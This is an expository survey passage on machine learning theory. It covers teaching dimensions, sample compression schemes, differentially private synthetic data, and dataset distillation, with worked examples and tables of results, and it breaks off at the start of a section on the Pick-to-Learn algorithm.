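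A single concept can make the teaching dimension of a class very large. Moran and colleagues consider the class of labellings of n points with at most one 1. One positive example is enough to teach any concept that has a 1. Teaching the all-0 concept takes n examples, because any point left out could be the one labelled 1. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore n, although its VC dimension is 1.

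### Teaching the easy concepts first

The recursive teaching dimension avoids this problem by ordering the concepts. We remove the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, then repeat with the remaining concepts, whose teaching sets now only have to distinguish them from one another. The dimension is the size of the largest teaching set we use. In the last example, we first remove the concepts with a 1, which need one example each. Only the all-0 concept is left, and it needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner picks the one removed last.

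For infinite classes, the VC dimension d does not limit this number. The class of thresholds at rational numbers, over the domain of rational numbers, has d = 1, but no concept in it has a finite teaching set. Any finite set of labelled points leaves a gap just below the target threshold, and other thresholds in that gap fit the same labels.

For finite classes, the bound Moran and colleagues proved in 2015 grew with the size of the class. Chen, Cheng and Tang soon replaced it with O(d · 2^d), which does not depend on class size. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) then proved a bound of 39.3752d² − 3.6330d, or about 3,900 examples for d = 10.

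Removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so it is enough to show that every finite class contains a concept with a small teaching set. Hu and colleagues do this by fixing the labels of a few points at a time. Let α be about 1.718, and call a class *x*-limited if it produces at most α^x of the 2^x possible labellings of any x points. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, every class of VC dimension d is x-limited when x is at least about 4.72d. A 1-limited class gives each point only one label, so it has a single concept.

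Suppose a class is (x + 1)-limited. We choose a set Y of k points and fix their labels so that the set G of remaining concepts is as small as possible but not empty. If k is about 3.5x, then G must be x-limited.

To see why, suppose that G produces more than α^x labellings of some set Z of x points, and take any point w in Y. The whole class has at most α^(x+1) labellings of Z and w together, so at least 28% of G's labellings of Z never occur with the opposite label of w. These labellings force w to have the label we fixed. Averaging over the k points in Y, we find one labelling of Z that forces the labels of at least x of them. If we fix Z with this labelling instead of fixing those x points, we still use at most k points and keep only concepts from G, but we exclude the concepts in G that label Z differently. Fewer concepts then remain, which contradicts the choice of Y.

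Each step therefore fixes about 3.5x points and lowers x by one. Going from 4.72d down to 1 takes about 39.4d² points in total.

Nobody knows whether a linear bound holds. Chen and colleagues used a computer search to find classes whose recursive teaching dimension is 5/3 times their VC dimension, but the ratio would have to grow without limit to rule out O(d). Even for d = 2, Hu and colleagues could only place the worst case between 3 and 6. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) still describes the linear bound as a conjecture.

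### No-clash teaching

Goldman and Mathias proposed a general test for collusion in 1996. Under this test, a learner that identifies a concept from its teaching set must give the same answer after seeing more examples that the concept labels correctly.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked out the fewest examples that this test allows. If two concepts both fit all the examples in their two teaching sets combined, a learner given all these examples would have to answer with both concepts. So for any two concepts, at least one must fail to fit the other's teaching set. This no-clash condition is also sufficient, because only one concept can fit every example received and have its teaching set among them, and the learner can answer with that concept. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest size of teaching sets that meet the condition.

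On the circle of four points, one example per concept is now enough. The teacher presents {1, 2} with "point 1 is positive", {2, 3} with "point 2 is positive", and so on. The concept {4, 1} also fits the example for {1, 2}, but {1, 2} does not fit the example for {4, 1}, "point 4 is positive", so the two concepts do not clash.

The invented threshold point from the first section also passes the test. It represents the threshold at 5.0 by the point 5.0 with label 0. Of any two thresholds, the higher one gives the lower one's point the label 1, so the two never clash. One synthetic point is therefore enough even on the real line, where no finite set of examples singles out a threshold.

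The one-example code from the section on Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture also meets the condition for the class of all labellings of two points. Splitting m points into pairs and using the code on each pair teaches any labelling with m/2 examples, rounded up. No method does better, because if two labellings differ at only one point, at least one of their teaching sets must contain that point. Each labelling differs from m others in this way, so the average teaching set has at least m/2 points.

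| Class | VC dimension | Teaching | Recursive teaching | No-clash teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one 1 among n points | 1 | n | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbours on a circle of four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All labellings of m points | m | m | m | m/2, rounded up |
| Warmuth's class, on a circle of five | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No known class has a no-clash dimension above its VC dimension, d. The best general upper bound is the quadratic bound for recursive teaching, which also applies to the no-clash dimension. For maximum classes, the no-clash dimension is at most d, because the matchings used in their unlabelled compression schemes satisfy the no-clash condition.

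Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, studied the class in which each concept is a vertex of a planar graph together with its neighbours. They proved that two examples are always enough, improving the previous bound of five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete when the class can be any subset of these neighbourhoods. When they wrote in October 2026, it was still unknown whether d examples suffice for every class.

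### Why a teaching set is not a compression scheme

The points in a teaching set may be missing from the sample. For example, take all 1,024 labellings of ten points. For each concept, add a point that only that concept labels 1. The VC dimension is still 10, and one example now teaches any concept. But if the sample is the ten original points, the compressor can't send the added ones. Without side information, it has to keep at least three examples, by the count in the section on Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture.

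If the summary can include points outside the sample, the compressor can choose a concept that fits the sample and send that concept's teaching set. The reconstructor returns a concept from the class, so the ordinary VC bound limits the error. Combined with a 2017 result by Hu and colleagues, this gives every finite class a synthetic summary of O(d²) labelled points. Cai and colleagues reached nearly the same size with subsets of the sample in 2026.

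Compression sometimes needs fewer examples than teaching because its definition doesn't forbid collusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a scheme by Darnstädt and colleagues that compresses any labelling of five points to two examples, while no-clash teaching needs three. If we used that scheme to teach, extra correct examples could change the learner's answer.

### Li's announcement of March 2026

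Li (2026), in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions*, announced a scheme of size d for every finite class, which would have proved the strongest form of the sample compression conjecture. The construction is recursive teaching with d examples per concept. It starts with whole concepts, so the "sample" is the entire domain. It looks for labelled sets of d points that exactly one concept fits, assigns each set to that concept, then removes the concepts that have received a set and repeats the search.

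Li's proof requires at least one such set in every round. Li argues that the VC dimension would otherwise exceed d, but Warmuth's class, with d = 2, is a counterexample. There are 40 ways to choose and label two of its five points, and each fits two or three concepts, so the procedure stops before assigning anything.

The step from whole concepts to arbitrary samples has a separate problem. Li runs the same procedure on the sample's points to list possible summaries, but two different samples can share a summary. This happens in the paper's own example, a class of ten concepts on four points. One sample labels the first three points 1, 0, 0, and only the concept 1001 fits. Another labels the first, second and fourth points 1, 0, 0, and only 1010 fits. The procedure lets the compressor summarise both as "the first point is 1 and the second is 0". The reconstructor returns one concept for that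 summary, so it mislabels a point in one of the two samples.

In April, Liu and Li reduced the claim to saying that the no-clash dimension is at most d. Warmuth's class does not contradict this bound, since its no-clash dimension is 2. But the proof still relies on the round-by-round procedure, which fails on that class, so the bound remains unproved.

### Summaries that answer many questions

A teaching set describes one concept. Another kind of summary describes a dataset by approximating the fraction of the data that each concept in a class labels 1. An ε-approximation is a subset of the data on which each of these fractions is within ε of its value on the full dataset.

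Suppose we have the incomes of 1,000 people and want to know what fraction earn less than any given amount a. We sort the incomes and keep the 50th, 150th, 250th and so on up to the 950th. If exactly three of these ten incomes are below a, then at least 250 and at most 349 of the original ones are. The subset's answer, 30%, is off by at most 5 percentage points, and the same error bound holds for every a.

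A random subset works for any class of VC dimension d. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) states a theorem that a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² random draws are enough with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the dataset is.

If the data have labels, we can preserve each concept's error rate instead. The concept with the lowest error on the subset then comes within 2ε of the lowest possible error on the full data. This guarantee is weaker than that of sample compression, which has to recover every label. With ε = 0.05 and a million examples, a concept that fits the subset perfectly may mislabel 50,000 of the other examples.

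### Why privacy rules out real rows

Publishing an ε-approximation made of real rows reveals some people's exact data. So does publishing the rectangle scheme's summary, which contains the weights and heights of up to four men.

Differential privacy makes the objection precise. As defined in the previous section, it requires that changing one row multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^η. The looser (η, τ) version allows that probability to rise by a further τ.

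Suppose that one person's row contains an income that nobody else has. If we replaced that row, no subset of the data could contain this income, so the probability of publishing it would be zero. With the row in the data, the probability can therefore be at most τ. A random subset of 400 rows out of a million includes any given person with probability 0.0004, so it meets the definition only if τ is at least that large. That is far too permissive, since it allows us to publish 400 people's complete records. Researchers usually require τ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of rows. When τ is zero, the published subset can never include a unique row.

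### Choosing a synthetic dataset at random

Blum, Ligett and Roth showed in 2008 that a private synthetic dataset can be used to answer every question in a class of finite VC dimension. They choose one at random from all possible small datasets, whether or not the rows are real, favouring accurate ones.

Let X be a finite domain with |X| points, and suppose we have n real rows. The candidates are all lists of m points from X, where m is about d/ε². A candidate's error is the largest gap, over all concepts in the class, between the fraction of the candidate's rows that the concept labels 1 and the same fraction of the real rows. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, picks each candidate with probability proportional to

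e^(−ηn · error/2).

Replacing one real row changes a candidate's error by at most 1/n, so it changes this weight by a factor of at most e^(η/2). To get probabilities, we divide by the sum of all the weights, which also changes by at most that factor. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^η, as privacy requires.

At least one candidate is accurate, because an ε-approximation made of real rows is on the list. The mechanism will almost never pick that one, but it has a good chance of picking another that is nearly as accurate. A standard bound, which Moran and Yan (2026) restate in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen candidate's error exceeds the smallest one by at most

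(2/(ηn)) · (m ln|X| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m ln|X| is the logarithm of the number of possible summaries, the same quantity that limited the error of synthetic summaries in the previous section. To keep this extra error below ε, n must be of order d ln|X|/(ε³η). Blum, Ligett and Roth's bound has this form, up to a factor of log(1/ε).

For the income question, ten synthetic incomes are enough. Suppose there are 2^20 (about a million) possible incomes and η = 1. With 5,730 real rows, the mechanism adds at most 5 percentage points of error with 99% confidence, so every answer is within 10 points of the truth. If we record incomes with twice as many binary digits, we need about 11,300 rows. With unlimited precision, the bound gives no guarantee for any number of rows.

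Even this small example has 2^200 candidates, about 10^60, so we can't run the mechanism by listing them all. Ullman and Vadhan later showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient private algorithm can produce accurate synthetic data in general, even if the questions concern only pairs of yes-or-no attributes.

### Private release and private learning

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer proved that a private synthetic dataset that preserves error rates also gives a private learner. We pick the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on the synthetic rows, and its error on the real data is within 2ε of the best. This step doesn't weaken privacy, because nothing we compute from a private output alone can reveal more about the real rows than the output does. *Simultaneous Private Learning of Multiple Concepts* (2015) uses the same idea to learn k concepts from the same people's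 data, and the number of rows needed grows only with log k.

Bousquet, Livni and Moran proved the converse in *Synthetic Data Generators* (2019). If a class has a private learner that always returns a concept from the class and also works with noisy labels, then it has private synthetic data. Their proof uses a game between a generator and a discriminator. The generator proposes a distribution over synthetic points. The discriminator, which is the private learner, receives real points labelled 1 and synthetic points labelled 0, and looks for a concept that tells them apart. If it finds a concept whose frequency differs by more than ε between the real and synthetic points, the generator adjusts its distribution and the game repeats. The generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator's private answers, so its final distribution is also private.

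The number of rounds depends on the class's Littlestone dimension with the roles of points and concepts swapped. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when the adversary picks points one at a time and the learner must predict each label in turn. It is at least as large as the VC dimension. Bousquet and colleagues' bounds do not depend on the size of the domain, unlike those of Blum, Ligett and Roth.

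Earlier work had shown that a class is privately learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line fail this condition. An adversary can keep asking about the middle of the range where the threshold might still be, and declare every prediction wrong. With 2^20 possible incomes this forces 20 mistakes, but on the real line the adversary can continue forever. No private synthetic dataset can therefore answer threshold questions for every distribution of incomes on the line, even though thresholds have a compression scheme that keeps a single example. Some dependence on the precision of the data is unavoidable, although it may be very weak. The known lower bound for private learning grows only as fast as log* of the Littlestone dimension, where log* is the number of times we must take a base-2 logarithm to get down to 1. For the 2^20 incomes, the Littlestone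 dimension is 20 and its log* is 4.

Recent work has brought the upper bounds much closer to this. *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (2025) settles the case d = 1 up to smaller factors. In October 2026, Moran and Yan proved that O(ℓ log ℓ) examples are enough to privately learn any class of Littlestone dimension ℓ, improving on the previous bound of about ℓ⁵. Their general learner may return a rule from outside the class, so Bousquet and colleagues' theorem does not directly turn this bound into one for synthetic data.

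Moran and Yan also give a learner for linear subspaces whose output stays in the class. Each concept labels the vectors in a subspace of dimension at most d with 1 and all others with 0. The learner selects among subset summaries, which here are the subspaces spanned by at most d of the positive examples. With n examples, there are at most (en/d)^d candidates, regardless of the domain's size. But the candidates depend on the data, and choosing a subspace that only one person's vector makes possible would reveal that this person was in the sample.

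The learner therefore favours smaller subspaces. A candidate gains one point for each positive example it contains and loses about 33 for each dimension, if η = 1 and τ is one in a million. A dimension that depends on a single person adds one point and loses about 33, so the learner almost never chooses it, and τ accounts for the small probability that it does. For d = 5 and 10,000 examples, the chosen subspace misses at most 261 examples with 99% confidence. Moran and Yan cite a method for extending such learners to noisy labels without leaving the class, so by the theorem of Bousquet and colleagues, subspaces also have private synthetic data.

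### Questions outside the class

Anyone can use a published private synthetic dataset to answer any number of questions or train any model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Publishing a second dataset about the same people weakens the guarantee, because the two values of η add up. *A Minimax Distortion View of Differentially Private Query Release* (2014) points out that most methods build the dataset for a particular set of questions and guarantee its accuracy only for those.

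Suppose that half of the people in a dataset are young with low incomes, and the other half are old with high incomes. A synthetic dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations of age and income correctly answers every question about age alone or income alone. But 25% of its rows are young people with high incomes, and the real data has none. A model trained to predict income from age would learn nothing from the synthetic rows, although age determines income in the real ones.

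Errors can also be large relative to a small group's size, because ε limits only the absolute error in each fraction. If 1% of real patients have a disease and ε is 0.05, the synthetic dataset may contain no patients with the disease, or four times as many as it should.

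## Dataset distillation: training sets made by optimisation, 2018 to 2026

Dataset distillation aims for a small set of examples from which a given training procedure produces a model about as accurate as one trained on the full data. Private synthetic data, by contrast, approximates the answers to a fixed set of questions. Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced dataset distillation in *Dataset Distillation* (2018), and most work since has been on images. Researchers usually give the size of a distilled set in images per class. ImageNet-1K has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so ten images per class is 10,000 images, or 0.8% of the original.

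Dataset distillation has a much looser goal than a compression scheme, which must recover every label in every realizable sample and has a proved error bound for every distribution. A distilled set only has to give average accuracy similar to that of the full training set, on one dataset and with one way of training, and researchers check this by testing the trained network on held-out images. Even with 50 images per class, networks trained on recent distilled versions of ImageNet-1K mislabel more than 30% of the test images.

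### An inner loop and an outer loop

Let S be the synthetic set and θ(S) the parameters from training on it. We want the S for which θ(S) has the lowest average loss on the real data. An inner loop trains a model on the current S. An outer loop measures that model's loss on real data, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of each synthetic image, and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss.

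A small illustration uses the three real examples from the earlier regression case, (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). On these, a line with slope w has an average squared error of 4.667w² − 8.667w + 4.667, which reaches its minimum of 0.64 at w = 0.93. The synthetic set is a single point (1, y). Training on it takes one gradient step of size 0.5 from w = 0 on half the squared error, which gives w = 0.5y.

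If y starts at 1, w = 0.5 and the error on the real data is 1.5. The derivative of that error with respect to y is −2, so the outer loop raises y. With an outer step size of 0.2, y moves to 1.4 and then 1.61, and the error falls to 0.89 and then 0.71. The error approaches its minimum as y approaches 1.86.

The resulting point suits only this training procedure. If we trained on (1, 1.86) until the model fitted it exactly, we would get w = 1.86, and the error on the real data would be 4.67, the same as for the untrained model with w = 0.

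Wang and colleagues showed that, for a linear model with D features, the synthetic set needs at least D points if one gradient step has to reach the best weights from any starting weights. With fewer points, the weights can change in some direction without affecting any prediction on the synthetic set, so the gradient step cannot correct an error in that direction. If the starting weights are fixed, a single point is enough.

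For a neural network, the outer loop has to differentiate through every step of the inner loop. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (Abbasi, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2026) describes this as demanding in both computation and memory. *Remember the Past* (2022) uses 150 to 200 inner-loop steps, far fewer than normal training on a large dataset.

### Cheaper ways to make the images

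Many later methods replace the loss on real data with a target that is easier to compute. Gradient matching, which Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen introduced in 2020, adjusts the synthetic images until they give a network nearly the same gradient as real images do. Distribution matching compares statistics of the features a network computes from real and synthetic images.

Cazenavette and colleagues compare longer stretches of training in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022). They first train networks on real data and save the parameters along the way. A student network then starts from one set of saved parameters, trains for some steps on the synthetic images, and should end up close to a later saved set. The loss is the squared distance between the student's final parameters and that later set, divided by the squared distance between the two saved sets. The student trains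 on a small batch of synthetic images at each step, because differentiating through steps that use all of them takes too much memory.

For some models, a formula replaces the inner loop. Kernel ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and the formula gives the best weights exactly. Nguyen, Chen and Lee used this method in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020), where ten learned images outperformed hundreds or thousands of ordinary ones for this kind of model. With a suitable kernel, the formula also describes the training of an infinitely wide neural network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) notes that the squared error in these methods can penalise a correct answer more than a wrong one. If the target is 1 and any positive output counts as correct, a correct output of 3 has a squared error of 4, while a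 wrong output of −0.1 has a squared error of 1.21.

These methods need too much computation for large images and large networks. In 2023, researchers began using a teacher, a network already trained on the full dataset, to guide the creation of synthetic images and then label them. SRe²L adjusts synthetic images until they match statistics stored in the teacher. RDED cuts out patches of real photographs that the teacher classifies with high confidence and joins them into collages.

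Many recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. D⁴M groups encoded real images into clusters and generates new images from the cluster centres. In *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2025) steer each step towards images that the generator represents similarly to real images of the same class. In *EVLF*, Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) combine a text description of the class with an encoded real image before noise removal starts. They found that text added only during noise removal tends to dominate and distort the picture.

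### One point can carry a whole linear model

Ridge regression on a single point x with label y chooses the weight vector w that minimises

(w·x − y)² + λ|w|²,

where the penalty λ > 0 keeps the weights small. Any part of w at right angles to x increases the penalty without changing the prediction, so the solution is a multiple of x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = xy / (|x|² + λ).

Suppose we want training to return some particular non-zero w. We pick any positive number s and set

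x = s·w and y = (s²|w|² + λ)/s.

Then |x|² + λ = s·y, so the solution is s·w·y/(s·y) = w. For example, to get w = (3, 4) with λ = 1, we can take s = 0.1, so the point is (0.3, 0.4) and its label is 12.5. The formula returns 12.5/1.25 = 10 times the point, or (3, 4).

This works in any number of dimensions and for weights learned from any amount of data. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a linear model with one output has 3,072 weights, and one synthetic image can determine all of them. At 32 bits per weight, that one image encodes about 98,000 bits. As with the digit code, the number of points doesn't measure how much information a synthetic set contains.

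The data point is again specific to the training procedure. If we halve λ to 0.5 and keep the same point, training returns (5, 6.67) instead of (3, 4). With s = 1, the point is (3, 4) with label 26, and the same change in λ gives (3.06, 4.08). A larger s therefore makes the result much less sensitive to the penalty.

### How many points are enough

Chen, Huang and Weng proved in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) that k synthetic points, one per class, are sufficient and in general necessary for ridge regression with k classes. A linear classifier with k classes has k weight vectors, and training makes each one a combination of the synthetic points, so fewer than k points can't produce k independent vectors.

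If we fix the labels, the penalty used on the synthetic set must also be small enough. In the single-point case with label 1, s must satisfy s²|w|² − s + λ = 0, which has a real solution only if λ is at most 1/(4|w|²). For w = (3, 4), this limit is 0.01. If we instead fix the points and choose only their labels, we need as many points as there are features, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

Chen, Huang and Weng also tested the construction on CIFAR-10. A linear model reached a test accuracy of 39.48% whether it was trained on all 50,000 images or on ten synthetic ones. With features from an untrained neural network, accuracy was 47.86% with the full set and 47.87% with the synthetic set. Distillation loses almost no accuracy here, but the models are poor classifiers with either training set. The synthetic images can look like random noise and still work. The method computes them directly, so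 making 50 images per class for CIFAR-100 took 25 seconds on a GPU, compared with an estimated 110 hours for the kernel method of Nguyen and colleagues.

Izzo and Zou (2023), in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset Distillation*, look for sets that also work when the training procedure changes. For generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, they recover one trained model exactly from a single point. For linear regression, they construct a larger set that gives the same weights as the full data under any penalty that doesn't depend on the data, even if we later add more examples to both. According to Chen, Huang and Weng, this set has one point per feature. Izzo and Zou prove that logistic regression has no similar set.

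For linear regression, we can find a synthetic set by matching its loss to that of the real data on randomly chosen linear rules. As explained earlier, the average products of pairs of coordinates determine this loss. With q coordinates there are q(q + 1)/2 of these averages, or 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and its label. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* shows that this many rules are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With fewer than q(q + 1)/2 rules, a synthetic set may match the loss on every chosen rule and still give a very different loss on another.

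Kernel models can be harder to distil. With a Gaussian kernel, the trained predictor is a sum of bumps, one centred on each of the n real examples. Bumps with different centres are linearly independent, so fewer than n synthetic points generally can't reproduce the sum exactly.

Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets*, allow a small error instead. Their bound uses the effective degrees of freedom D, the sum of μ/(μ + nλ) over the eigenvalues μ of the n by n matrix of similarities between examples. A direction in which the data vary a lot adds nearly 1 to D, and one in which they hardly vary adds nearly 0. About D log D synthetic points are enough to produce a predictor whose average squared difference from the full-data predictor on the training points is at most 8λ.

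The theorem assumes, among other things, that the labels are bounded and come from a fixed function plus noise. It shows only that such a predictor can be built from the synthetic points, and ordinary training on them might return a different one. Chen, Huang and Weng note that the number of points can be of order √n log n, which is about 2,400 for 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. They show that one point per class is enough again when each possible combination of features has an input that produces it. For deep nonlinear networks with more features than inputs, one point per class is generally not enough, and the smallest sufficient number is unknown.

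All of these results are for fixed features, but neural networks learn their features during training. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* studies a two-layer network with L hidden units and d inputs, where the target depends on only r directions in the input space. In this setting, distilled data can reproduce an accurate network using about r²d + L stored numbers, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and L = 500, this is about 4,500 numbers, while the network's first layer has 500,000 weights.

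### A scaling law and its assumptions

*Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, from December 2025, compares a model trained on k synthetic points with one trained on the real data. Once training is long enough and the real datasets are large enough, the gap between their test losses is at most a floor plus a term of order 1/√k. Halving the 1/√k term takes four times as many points. The paper uses the floor to explain why accuracy often levels off as researchers add images, although the floor may also fall as k grows.

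The bound assumes that the loss and the size of each parameter update are limited, and that the test loss changes smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes that when two runs start from different parameters, each training step shrinks the distance between their parameters by a fixed factor. This last assumption is strong for deep networks, which usually end up with different parameters when they start from different random values.

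Because the synthetic points depend on the real data, the full theorem has an extra term of order √(I/k), where I is the mutual information between the two datasets. If each synthetic image carries B bits of new information about the real data, I is about kB and the term doesn't shrink as k grows. The 1/√k law therefore holds only if the synthetic set contains limited information about the real one.

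A second result covers families of training setups that differ in network, optimiser or image alterations. The number of points needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of substantially different setups, so a set that must work for 1,000 of them needs about three times as many points as a set for ten. The paper proves a matching lower bound under the further assumption that different setups produce clearly different updates.

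### Distilled images against real ones

In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared distilled sets with equally large sets of real photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on each set with different kinds of labels. A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for every class. For the soft-label columns below, the student got a new soft label for each altered copy of an image it saw during training.

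The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet-1K, in percent, for 10, 50 and 100 images per class.

| Training set | Hard, 10 | Hard, 50 | Hard, 100 | Soft, 10 | Soft, 50 | Soft, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 5.1 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Real images of suitable difficulty | 10.3 | 38.1 | 47.2 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| SRe²L | 2.8 | 9.8 | 14.9 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 61.4 |
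| D⁴M | 5.7 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| RDED | 14.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 32.1 | 54.4 | 58.6 |

With hard labels, training on the full dataset for the same amount of computation gave 41.9%, 62.5% and 65.9%.

RDED, which makes collages from pieces of real photographs, is the only distillation method in the table that clearly beats random real images with hard labels at every size. At 100 images per class, it is still worse than whole photographs of suitable difficulty. Dey and colleagues made collages from photographs of suitable difficulty, which raised accuracy to 15.3%, 41.7% and 46.3%. At 100 images per class, however, the best set of whole photographs in the same comparison reached 47.8%.

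Generated images do better on smaller problems. Su and colleagues tested their diffusion method on ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and ImageWoof, which has ten dog breeds. The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 with hard labels.

| Dataset | Images per class | Random real images (%) | Distilled images (%) | Full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 10 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 95.3 |
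| ImageNette | 50 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 95.3 |
| ImageNette | 100 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| ImageWoof | 10 | 30.9 | 43.9 | 89.0 |
| ImageWoof | 50 | 54.0 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| ImageWoof | 100 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 89.0 |

On both datasets, 50 distilled images per class train a model about as well as 100 random real ones, but both sets fall well short of the full data. The generator had already learned from all of ImageNet, so its images can contain information from far more photographs than the few they replace.

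### How much comes from soft labels

In the ImageNet-1K table, SRe²L's accuracy with ten images per class rises from 2.8% to 30.9% when soft labels replace hard ones, with the images unchanged. The soft labels come from a teacher model trained on the full dataset, so they carry information that the distilled images may lack.

Sucholutsky and Schonlau optimised the labels along with the images in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019). Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis tested how much the labels contribute on their own in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024). They picked real training images at random, gave them soft labels from a teacher network, and got accuracy comparable to that of distillation methods. *DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that such images beat the distilled ones in most of its comparisons. Even networks trained on random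 noise images with soft labels did much better than guessing.

The advantage of trajectory matching also disappears with soft labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, Dey and colleagues trained a small network on ten images per class. With hard labels, trajectory matching gave 20.1% accuracy and random real images gave 6.9%. With one fixed soft label per image, both gave 26.1%.

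Training details can matter as much as the choice of method. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) trained ResNet-18 on ten random real images per class with soft labels. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 37.7% when the batch size fell from 1,024 to 32. A new method tested with small batches could therefore appear to beat a random baseline tested with large ones, even if its images were no better.

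The newest generated images seem to help when there are very few. With soft labels and 10 images per class on ImageNet-1K, Su and colleagues reached 49.1% accuracy and *EVLF* reached 51.3%, compared with 28.8% for random images in the table. With 50 images per class, they reached 62.7% and 61.9%, compared with 58.1% for random images. The training setups differ, so the images may account for only part of these gaps.

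Soft labels can also take up far more space than the images. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) reports 570 MB of soft labels for 15 MB of images, a ratio of 38, at one image per class on ImageNet-1K. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports a ratio above 200 on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes.

Ten images per class with all their soft labels take about 5.9 GB, enough space for 390 images per class with hard labels. In tests by Dey and colleagues, 100 random real images per class with hard labels gave 40.9%, more than any of the soft-labelled sets of ten images per class, and would take about 1.5 GB. However, training on the 100 real images per class takes more computation, and the newest distilled sets of ten images per class do better than 40.9%.

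Compressing the labels makes soft-labelled sets competitive again. Abbasi and colleagues train a small network to encode each soft label as a few entries from a shared codebook. With RDED's images at ten per class, reducing the labels to a fortieth of their size lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 36.3%. The images and labels together take about 0.3 GB. In the table, 50 random real images per class with hard labels would take about 0.75 GB and give 28.5% accuracy. The saving comes more from compressing the teacher's labels than from distilling the images, since real photographs could use compressed labels too.

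### Training a different network

Methods that imitate the training of one network may not work for another. When Dey and colleagues tried trajectory matching with ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, the loss stayed at about 0.999 for training sets of very different quality, meaning the student ended almost as far from its target as it had started. A later version of the method made hardly any progress in 10,000 updates to the images.

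Images from diffusion models transfer better, because their construction doesn't depend on a particular classifier. Su and colleagues gave their ImageNet-1K images soft labels from a ResNet-18 teacher and trained several networks on them. With 50 images per class, accuracy was 62.7% for ResNet-18, 68.1% for the larger ResNet-101, 65.2% for EfficientNet-B0, 61.7% for a Swin Transformer and 61.4% for MobileNet-V2. RDED's collages gave lower accuracy in the same test, with 58.5% for EfficientNet-B0 and 53.2% for the Swin Transformer. Every network learned from the same teacher's labels, so these results don't show how well the images would transfer with hard labels.

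Distilled images can also help a network learn a different task. *EVLF* pretrained a small network on distilled ImageNet-1K images and then trained it on real photographs of flowers. The network reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 59.4% without pretraining and 56.8% after pretraining on random real images. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on distilled images improved accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points over no pretraining.

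Using only part of a distilled set can remove its advantage over real images. Su and colleagues took ten of the 100 images per class that another diffusion method, MGD³, had made for ImageWoof. A ResNet-18 trained on them reached 29.8% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for a set made at ten images per class and 30.9% for ten random real images per class. With Su and colleagues' own method, accuracy fell from 43.9% for the set made at that size to 39.4% for the subset. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, conclude more generally that distilled data cannot replace real data for training outside the standard test setting.

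## Error bounds for neural networks from retained examples and learned messages, 2023 to 2026

Distilled datasets usually come without a proved error bound. Compression theory could supply one for a network trained on a few retained real examples, but ordinary training uses every example, so no small subset determines the final network. *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) solved this problem by wrapping an outer loop around any training procedure.

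### Pick-to-Learn

The algorithm starts with an initial network and an empty training set. It finds the example in the full sample on which the network has the highest loss. The algorithm stops if that loss is low enough, which in a two-class problem means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half. Otherwise, it adds the example to the training set, trains the network on that set, and checks the remaining examples again.

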